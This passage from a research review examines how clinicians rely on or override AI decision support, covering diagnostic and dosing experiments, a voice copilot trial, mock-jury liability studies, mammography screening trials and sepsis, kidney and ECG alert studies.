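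When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also spent nearly a second longer looking at the X-ray. They rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% in the other group, but Han and colleagues don't treat this small difference as evidence of better diagnosis. Looking back and forth more often could mean careful checking or confusion.

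*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a mammography study in which AI support led readers to look at less of the breast and spend longer on the lesions, and their accuracy improved. Because people can look at less of an image and perform better, researchers need to interpret gaze alongside the decisions people make.

### Explanations of treatment recommendations

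Before the simulation, the Imperial team had tested explanations on written cases. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of the same two drugs. For some patients, the doctors saw only a model's recommendation, and for others they also saw which data had most influenced it. The recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and the recommendation with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml.

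The explanation therefore added no measurable influence. Doctors who rated the explanations useful followed the explained recommendations no more closely than other doctors did. Some doctors said the data listed as influential made little physiological sense. The experiment did not test whether the explanations would help doctors reject wrong advice.

In an experiment reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Clinicians' choices averaged 0.36 without advice, 0.30 with a wrong recommendation, and 0.26 when the wrong recommendation came with a list of the patient features behind it.

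The list did not protect clinicians from the wrong recommendation. It may even have made the advice more persuasive, but the difference between 0.26 with the list and 0.30 with no explanation could be due to chance. As with heat maps, clinicians can't tell whether a model's output is right just by seeing which inputs affected it.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They accepted recommendations more readily when these were explained in clinical language than when they came with no explanation or with SHAP, a method that scores how much each piece of data raised or lowered a prediction. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right. If an explanation makes all advice more persuasive, it will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

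### A voice copilot in primary care consultations

In the Imperial simulation, physicians saw the advice only after assessing the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised experiment in which advice appeared during the conversation. In spring 2025, 13 family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients powered by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a copilot analysed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and suggestions for the physical examination. The doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses.

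The researchers chose difficult cases. After statistical adjustment, doctors' lists of diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the copilot and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis on the list was right 57.0% of the time with the copilot and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison favours the copilot because the doctors had no access to guidelines or other outside help. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot.

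To look for over-reliance, the researchers also ran the copilot silently in the 120 consultations where doctors couldn't see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same mistake in their first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who couldn't. At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 mistakes would have happened anyway, and about 8 would be due to seeing the suggestion.

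Even those eight are uncertain. The adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so there may have been no over-reliance or a great deal of it. The copilot's suggestions also depended on what the doctor asked, and doctors who could see them may have asked different questions, so the consultations in which it was wrong may have differed between the groups.

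The copilot seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 43.9 points, and to reduce accuracy in the easiest quarter, by 7.7 points. However, chance could produce part of this pattern, because the researchers defined difficulty by how often doctors without the copilot had been wrong in this same experiment. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate cases.

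### Why physicians caught so many unsafe doses

Physicians at Imperial probably caught so many of the unsafe doses because the doses were extreme. Other clinicians who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The 83% is therefore the rate at which physicians stopped advice that most of their colleagues would have considered unsafe. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of doses may have raised the figure. The realism of a simulation alone can't explain the high rate, since doctors in the simulated consultations often gave the same wrong diagnosis as the copilot.

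Physicians responded differently to a real model's errors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, each with 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors to choose from. Five specialists had rated every option in advance. Physicians shown a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians who hadn't seen it. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

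Even so, the physicians who saw a single recommendation chose one of the top-rated treatments 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the model, they would have done so only 31.8% of the time. Physicians without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose an option close to the recommendation, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These choices were much more likely to be top-rated than those further from the recommendation.

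Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that disagreement with the model made physicians reconsider the case. Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said anything like this. Another possible explanation is that the poor recommendations were often one step away from a good treatment, so moving partway towards them helped. Moving partway would not help with the extreme doses at Imperial, because it could still be dangerous.

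The Imperial physicians also chose their own doses before seeing the advice, so they had something to compare it with. But answering first can't be enough on its own, because the physicians who used CORA did so too and still gave up many right answers. The Imperial physicians also had no deadline and took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. The lack of a deadline may have mattered less than it seems, since a countdown did not make Rosbach's pathologists abandon right answers more often.

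The researchers had also told the physicians that the AI system had done well on past records but nobody had tested it prospectively on new patients. This gave the physicians good reason for caution, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's study first saw a run of correct suggestions.

The studies also differ in what counts as catching an error. A radiologist in Dratsch's experiment had to choose the right category for the mammogram, while a physician at Imperial only had to say that a machine should not give the recommended dose. Being asked that question may have prompted the Imperial physicians to think about safety. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

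The task at Imperial was also unusual for the physicians. In intensive care, they typically set a target for blood pressure or urine output, and the bedside nurse adjusts the doses to reach it. A nurse used to adjusting doses might question an extreme one before it reached the patient, but the nurse in the simulation had a script.

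## Interviews, surveys and studies of legal liability

When a physician moves partway towards a recommended dose, researchers can't tell why from the numbers alone. The physician may have partly believed the model, or accepted one part of its advice and rejected another. Researchers can learn more by asking clinicians to think aloud while they decide or by watching them at work, although people can only describe the influences they notice.

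### Thinking aloud about sepsis treatment

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians from one US hospital system to think aloud as they decided whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the fluids and vasopressors of four past patients with sepsis. They made the first patient's decision without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a copy of the AI Clinician, a well-known research model that searches old records for the doses associated with the best survival. The researchers picked moments when the model's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

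The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by how they used the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

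One senior doctor's reasoning is an example of negotiation. The model recommended a small dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor. The doctor said "I don't necessarily disagree", but planned to give fluids first and add the drug only if the patient had not responded within a couple of hours. A study that counted only full agreement would record this as a rejection. Another doctor agreed with the model's general plan and was happy to use the amount of fluid it recommended, because that left one less decision to make.

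Clinicians sometimes had good reason to reject a dose. The model's middle level of fluid was 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Guidelines suggest about 30 ml per kilogram for a patient with sepsis and low blood pressure, or 2,100 ml for a 70 kg patient. The model's levels came from dividing the doses in old records into equal-sized groups, and most four-hour periods in those records apparently involved very little fluid.

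The clinicians chose exactly what the model recommended in about 42% of decisions when they could see its advice and in 33% when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the model 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it explained its recommendations, but they did not agree with it more often. The explanations always came after the plain recommendation, so the higher ratings may reflect clinicians getting used to the system.

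The advice may have unsettled clinicians without persuading them. Their decisions matched the choice of most senior doctors in the study 63% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it, though this difference could be due to chance. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six fully matched the model's. One clinician who ignored the model and gave fluids as planned said the recommendation had prompted more thought about starting a vasopressor.

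### Agreement with guidelines, and alerts that add nothing

Eight of the 24 clinicians expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, which recommend fluids first and then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. When it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure seemed acceptable, one doctor spoke of "rapidly losing faith" in it. Checking advice against guidelines is a quick way to catch absurd recommendations, but it would also lead clinicians to reject advice that was better than the guidelines. There is some evidence that earlier vasopressors can help, though nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients.

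Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluids would help. Neither the model nor the participants had access to such tests. On a ward, a clinician who disagreed with a model might therefore examine the patient further instead of choosing immediately between the two opinions.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how separate pieces of AI information affect a clinician's reasoning. They followed six intensive care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. Each physician had AI support for three of the cases. Some screens recommended a treatment, while others showed a risk score, the patient's unusual features or what clinicians had done for similar patients.

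Merely mentioning a treatment on an AI screen seemed to make physicians consider it. For one patient, every AI screen mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these screens, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. If the effect is real, a list of options can change treatment even without a recommendation, and the usual measures of reliance would not detect this.

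Those measures can also overstate a model's influence. All six physicians who saw a recommendation to withdraw the same patient's second vasopressor accepted it, but most of the physicians who saw other screens or no AI also favoured withdrawing the drug.

When guidelines already settled a decision, as with prompt antibiotics for suspected sepsis, the physicians wanted AI only to confirm what they were doing. But one specialist described their unit as "an evidence-free zone", and the physicians were more interested in AI's help with decisions that vary from doctor to doctor, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment from a patient who is improving.

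Sivaraman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which clinicians complained that alerts flagged patients they already knew about, as Epic's first sepsis model often did at Michigan. Such alerts count as successes in a model's AUC, even though they add work for the nurses who have to acknowledge them.

### Junior and senior clinicians with the same tool

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in China, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics. AICare draws a curve of a patient's predicted risk over time, lists the main risk factors and adds a written summary from an LLM. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five without. The kidney specialists judged whether patients with kidney failure would die within a year, and the obstetricians judged the risk of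 premature birth.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that junior clinicians used AICare to structure their analysis, while senior ones tested its reasoning. In screen recordings, the seniors inspected points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for the juniors. The seniors also compared past trends with current results more often. In an interview, a chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison".

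The evidence about the juniors is much weaker, because only three had usable recordings. Clicking less could mean they used the display as a framework for their own thinking, but could equally mean they accepted the prediction without checking it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

Clinicians reported a lower workload with AICare, and their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale. It is much less clear whether they became more accurate. Among the eight participants whose accuracy the researchers could compare, it rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, or from 25 to 29 correct answers out of 40, which could easily be due to chance. Judging by the model's reported error rates, three of the ten test patients died, so someone who called every patient low-risk would have been right 70% of the time.

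Explanations made clinicians trust the model less when its reasoning looked wrong. One participant lost trust because the LLM had mentioned digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. Another said the model's emphasis on sodium and a hormone, instead of the usual albumin and potassium, "opened up my thinking". Both reactions are reasonable, but they depend on whether an explanation sounds medically plausible, so clinicians could also trust a wrong prediction if its explanation sounded plausible.

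### Radiologists and unexplained results

Clinicians have time to question a model when talking to a researcher, but may not when working in a busy department. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a large US hospital. Radiologists in one department were diagnosing lung cancer, those in another breast cancer, and those in the third were estimating children's bone age, a measure of how mature the skeleton is.

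In all three departments, the tools initially made radiologists less certain. The results often differed from the radiologists' readings and came with no explanation, so radiologists couldn't tell whether the mistake was theirs or the tool's. A colleague who disagreed could point to part of the image and discuss it.

Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of relating the tool's findings to their own, which Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices". This took considerable effort, and they were already overworked. Radiologists in the other two departments routinely ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

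The study can't establish why the lung radiologists were different, because the departments had different tasks and tools. The fieldwork also predates 2020, so the tools are now old. But the study shows that opacity can lead to both under-reliance and over-reliance, since ignoring a result and accepting it unexamined both save the effort of working out why it differs from the clinician's own judgment. It also suggests that how well a model works depends partly on how much time clinicians have to check its results, which a test of the model's accuracy wouldn't measure.

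### What physicians value in an LLM's diagnosis

LLMs give reasons, so physicians can judge the argument as well as the answer. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to rate and rank analyses of nine cases. For each case, the physicians compared analyses by six LLMs with those by a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another specialty. They scored each analysis on seven qualities, including diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the questions and clinical acceptability, which covers whether the advice is practical and accounts for risk.

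Clinical acceptability had the strongest association with the overall ranking, with a weight of 0.58 in the researchers' statistical model, compared with 0.36 for diagnostic accuracy. This may be partly because "clinically acceptable" is close to an overall verdict. But the physicians' comments also identified problems that an accuracy score can miss. One objected that an LLM had recommended large volumes of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, whose heart could not have coped with them. Another complained that an LLM had diagnosed tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests.

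Despite these criticisms, the physicians ranked the best LLMs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, slightly above the senior specialists. Both models now have stronger successors. Reading only the physicians' comments would leave someone with a much lower opinion of the LLMs than the rankings support.

Xu and colleagues also compared the physicians' ratings with the LLMs' scores on a diagnostic benchmark. LLMs with higher benchmark scores tended to get higher ratings, but the gains seemed to shrink among the highest scorers. This pattern is very uncertain because it is based on only six LLMs. The physicians could see reference answers while they scored the analyses, so their ratings show what they value when they know the right diagnosis. They may be much worse at recognising a good analysis without it.

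### What clinicians report and what they do

Surveys of how many clinicians use AI often count many uses besides decision support. In late 2024, the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed nearly 1,200 US physicians. About two thirds said they used AI at work, up from 38% a year earlier, but only about one in eight used it to help with diagnosis. More used it for paperwork, such as visit notes and discharge instructions. These figures are two years old, and use has probably grown since.

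Surveys are also a reasonable way to find out what clinicians worry about. *Radiologist burnout*, a review of AI's effects on the profession, cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI. Another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The review also cites a survey of US breast imaging specialists in which more than half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

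Clinicians' opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they use it. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed the false labels. At Imperial, the explanations physicians looked at most were not the ones they rated most useful. In the AICare study, senior clinicians reported slightly more trust than juniors (5.4 against 4.9 out of 7) but checked the model's predictions more.

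The AICare result makes sense if checking a model creates trust in it. A clinician who has tested a model and found it sound may report high trust and keep testing it, while another may report the same trust and stop checking. To tell them apart, a hospital needs records of what clinicians do when the model is wrong.

### Mock jurors and the radiologist who overruled AI

A clinician who disagrees with a model may also consider how the decision would look in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) describes a study in which mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that AI had found. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the study in NEJM AI in May 2025.

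Bernstein's team recruited 1,334 US adults. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 of them read about a radiologist being sued over a missed brain bleed, and the other 682 read about one being sued over a missed lung cancer. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the story, four of which involved AI. Participants then answered one yes-or-no question, which 2 Minute Medicine quotes: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

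| What participants learned | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

With about 130 people in each version, the gaps of 23 and 15 percentage points are uncertain by roughly 11 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

Jurors were more lenient when they learned about the AI's error rates. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that the share siding with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. In the version where the AI also missed the bleed, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the share fell from half to one third after participants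 learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

Many tools, including the second version of Epic's sepsis model, have a larger share of false alarms than that. A defence lawyer who presented a higher figure might persuade jurors that overriding an alert was reasonable, but the experiment did not test higher figures.

The headline about doctors who disagree with AI is broader than the evidence. In every version of the vignette, the radiologist missed a real abnormality and the patient suffered serious harm. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm also disagrees with AI, but that patient has no reason to sue. The participants read a short vignette, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another.

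A later experiment suggests that how the radiologist works with AI also matters. Penn State reported in March 2026 that mock jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the plaintiff if the radiologist had read a scan only once, after AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it twice. This is a relative increase, such as from 50% to nearly 75%. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports a sample of 282 people, so the size of the effect is fairly uncertain.

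### When AI recommends unusual treatment

Earlier experiments on treatment advice had more mixed results. Legal scholars had warned that doctors would risk liability by following AI advice that departed from standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in March 2020 with about 2,000 US adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). They excluded roughly a third of them, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Participants read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was always harmed, and participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

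In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with adults in the United States and Germany and with German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than a jury.

| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
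|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups thought worse of a doctor who rejected standard advice than of one who accepted it. This agrees with the radiology study, in which a doctor also ignored advice that would have been easy to defend. When the advice was unusual, whether the doctor accepted it mattered much less. In 2020, US adults rated acceptance about half a point higher than rejection, but by 2023 the difference had shrunk to 0.13 and could be due to chance.

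Tacconelli and colleagues go further and call the ratings for accepting and rejecting unusual advice statistically equivalent. Their test allowed for a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points. That limit is generous, because it exceeds the gap of about 0.7 points that they treat as important in US adults' and German physicians' ratings of standard advice. For German physicians, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 points in favour of rejecting unusual advice to 0.75 in favour of accepting it, so a meaningful preference for acceptance remains possible.

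The US penalty for rejecting standard advice also fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two experiments recruited participants through different companies, which could explain some of the change.

### How fear of a lawsuit could change reliance

Suppose an AI tool flags 100 brain scans that a radiologist considers normal, and two of the patients have a bleed. If the radiologist rejects all 100 flags, those two patients may have grounds to sue, and the mock-jury results suggest they would have a good chance of winning. If the radiologist orders another test for all 100 patients, 98 of them get a test they didn't need, but few are likely to sue. A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to act on flags they believe are false. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and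 makes patients anxious.

Relative AI reliance would rise and relative self-reliance would fall, but the radiologist would be no better at recognising disease. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep a permanent record of the AI's findings with the images, which would make it easier for a lawyer to show that a radiologist had overruled a correct flag.

Jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist who missed an abnormality when AI had missed it too, so an unflagged scan carries less legal risk than a flagged one. A radiologist with many scans to read might therefore spend less time on unflagged ones and make more omission errors.

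These are predictions about incentives, and none of the liability experiments measured what clinicians do. Courts have set few precedents, and most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury. Tacconelli and colleagues expect legal pressure to affect doctors mainly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers, so it could change practice even if individual doctors never consider the mock-jury results.

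Reading each scan both before and after seeing the AI's output might reduce legal risk, and it would also let the radiologist form an opinion independently first. Finding time for two readings would be difficult, especially in departments like those Lebovitz and colleagues observed.

In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and for AI companies to carry adequate insurance. If such a law protected doctors who followed wrong advice but not those who overrode correct advice, it would give doctors another reason to agree with the model.

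## Deployed systems and trials with patients

Mock juries and interviews do not show whether patients fare better when clinicians use a model. A randomised trial gives the best answer, because patients or clinicians are assigned the model at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. A before-and-after study compares a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed in the meantime could explain a difference. In other observational studies, clinicians choose when to use the model or how to respond to it, and their reasons can distort the results.

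### The Swedish mammography trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

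| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish a reduction. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% as an established reduction. The researchers wanted to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and the trial narrowly showed this.

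The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but roughly two thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. If the AI group had found its 6.4 cancers but had the same rate of interval cancers as the other group, 1.76 per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

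Finding more cancers is good if they would have become dangerous, but some would never have harmed the woman, and finding and treating those is overdiagnosis. In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 60 in situ cancers (which have not spread into surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without it. The European position paper counts most of the extra cancers as a benefit because they were small and invasive. That may be right, but two years of follow-up is too short to be sure.

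### How the score changed the radiologists' work

The AI system marked suspicious areas on the mammograms and scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe this workflow and give the interim results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

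| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

This cut the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For examinations that scored 8 or more, they first read the images without marks and then with them.

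Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the scores "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist should want stronger evidence before recalling a woman for more tests if her score is low, and accept weaker evidence if it is high. In signal detection terms, the score shifts the threshold c separately for each woman. Lång and colleagues therefore intended some of what a reader study would count as the influence of AI.

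The trial provides little evidence about whether individual radiologists relied on the system appropriately. Lång and colleagues argue that the scores and marks caused no harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The equal rates are evidence against radiologists recalling healthy women because of wrong marks, but they don't rule out omission errors, in which radiologists overlook cancers because the system has not marked them. Omission errors would leave the number of false positives the same or reduce it. The missed cancers would turn up later among the interval cancers, mixed with tumours that nobody could have seen on the mammogram.

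The radiologists didn't follow the system blindly. Their instructions were to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The system flagged 490 examinations at this level, and the radiologists recalled 189 of the women, 136 of whom had cancer. Either most of the other 301 looked like obvious false positives or the radiologists gave their own judgement more weight than the instructions allowed. Nobody recorded the radiologists' opinions before they saw the score, so their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't be calculated.

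The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read for. This largely rules out the possibility that better radiologists happened to work with AI. However, if working with AI made them worse at reading without it, standard screening would have performed worse than it normally does, making the benefit of AI look larger than it is.

### How German radiologists answered a warning

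An observational study in Germany recorded more about individual decisions. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use AI-supported software for that examination. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal". Its safety net gave a warning only after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious, and only if the model had rated it highly suspicious.

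Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, although the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. When a radiologist rejected a warning, the woman did not routinely have further tests, so the 52% rejection rate could reflect good judgement, missed cancers or both.

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists used the AI software more often for easy examinations. The model rated 59.4% of examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the group without AI. Adjustment can correct for the model's rating and for which radiologists read the examinations, but not for unrecorded reasons for using the software.

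The "normal" tag allows a rough check for omission errors, because the model also rated examinations whose radiologists didn't see the tag. Among examinations rated normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 (20 in 154,891) when at least one of them used the AI software, and 0.23 per 1,000 (25 in 107,164) when neither did. One would expect this difference if the tag made some radiologists less alert. Radiologists also read the tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor a warning.

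The evidence for omission errors is weak. The gap rests on only 45 cancers and is close to what chance could produce, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. When examinations were rated normal, radiologists referred a similar share for group discussion with AI (5.2%) and without it (5.1%), which would be surprising if the tag had made them careless. Even if the whole gap were real, it would amount to about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted a warning.

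### Sepsis alerts and the speed of the response

The best-known evidence that sepsis prediction saves lives comes from a study of TREWS, an early warning system from Johns Hopkins University. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five US hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients.

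This comparison can mislead because clinicians decided which alerts to confirm. Suppose 500 patients have typical sepsis, and 10% of them die. Another 500 have sepsis that is hard to recognise, and 20% die. The alert has no effect on whether any patient survives, but doctors quickly confirm 400 of the typical cases and only 200 of the hard-to-recognise ones.

| | Typical sepsis | Hard-to-recognise sepsis | Deaths | Death rate |
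|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 400 | 200 | 40 + 40 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed in time | 100 | 300 | 10 + 60 | 17.5% |

The death rate is 4.2 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly, even though the alert is useless. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, which would remove some of this difference, but they could adjust only for what the records contained. Short staffing may also make a ward slower to answer alerts and worsen its care.

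In a companion study, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner than other patients with sepsis. The alert may have prompted the earlier order, but a doctor who already suspected sepsis would probably both confirm the alert and order antibiotics promptly, so the difference may not be due to the alert.

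A before-and-after study avoids this problem by counting every patient with sepsis, whatever the clinician did with the alert. Boussina and colleagues (2024) ran such a study of COMPOSER, a sepsis model in two San Diego emergency departments, and found that the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points. But the period before the model was introduced included much of the Covid pandemic, so the two periods differed in many other ways.

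The trial with the strongest design in this area tested a much simpler tool than a trained model. Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched on electronic sepsis screening in random order across 45 Saudi hospital wards, with about 60,000 patients. The alert used a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with screening. The evidence that a prompt to look for sepsis can save lives is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding a trained model's predictions brings any further benefit.

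### Randomised trials of kidney and heart alerts

Accurate alerts may not improve patients' outcomes. Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury at six US hospitals to either an alert in their records or usual care. The software detected the injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which is also how doctors define the condition. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without one had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury.

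Among the 765 patients at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of those with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. Chance can produce a large difference in one subgroup of a trial, but this gap was big enough to take seriously. Clinicians with alerts changed some aspects of care, but the researchers found no sign that these changes explained the deaths. Automation bias in its usual sense is an unlikely explanation, because the patients did have the condition that the alert named.

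In a trial in Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a model that reads electrocardiograms and warns the doctor when a patient's risk of death is high. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The benefit was mainly in patients with high-risk readings, who also received more intensive care. This is consistent with the warnings drawing doctors' attention to the right patients, but the trial did not establish which of the doctors' actions prevented deaths.

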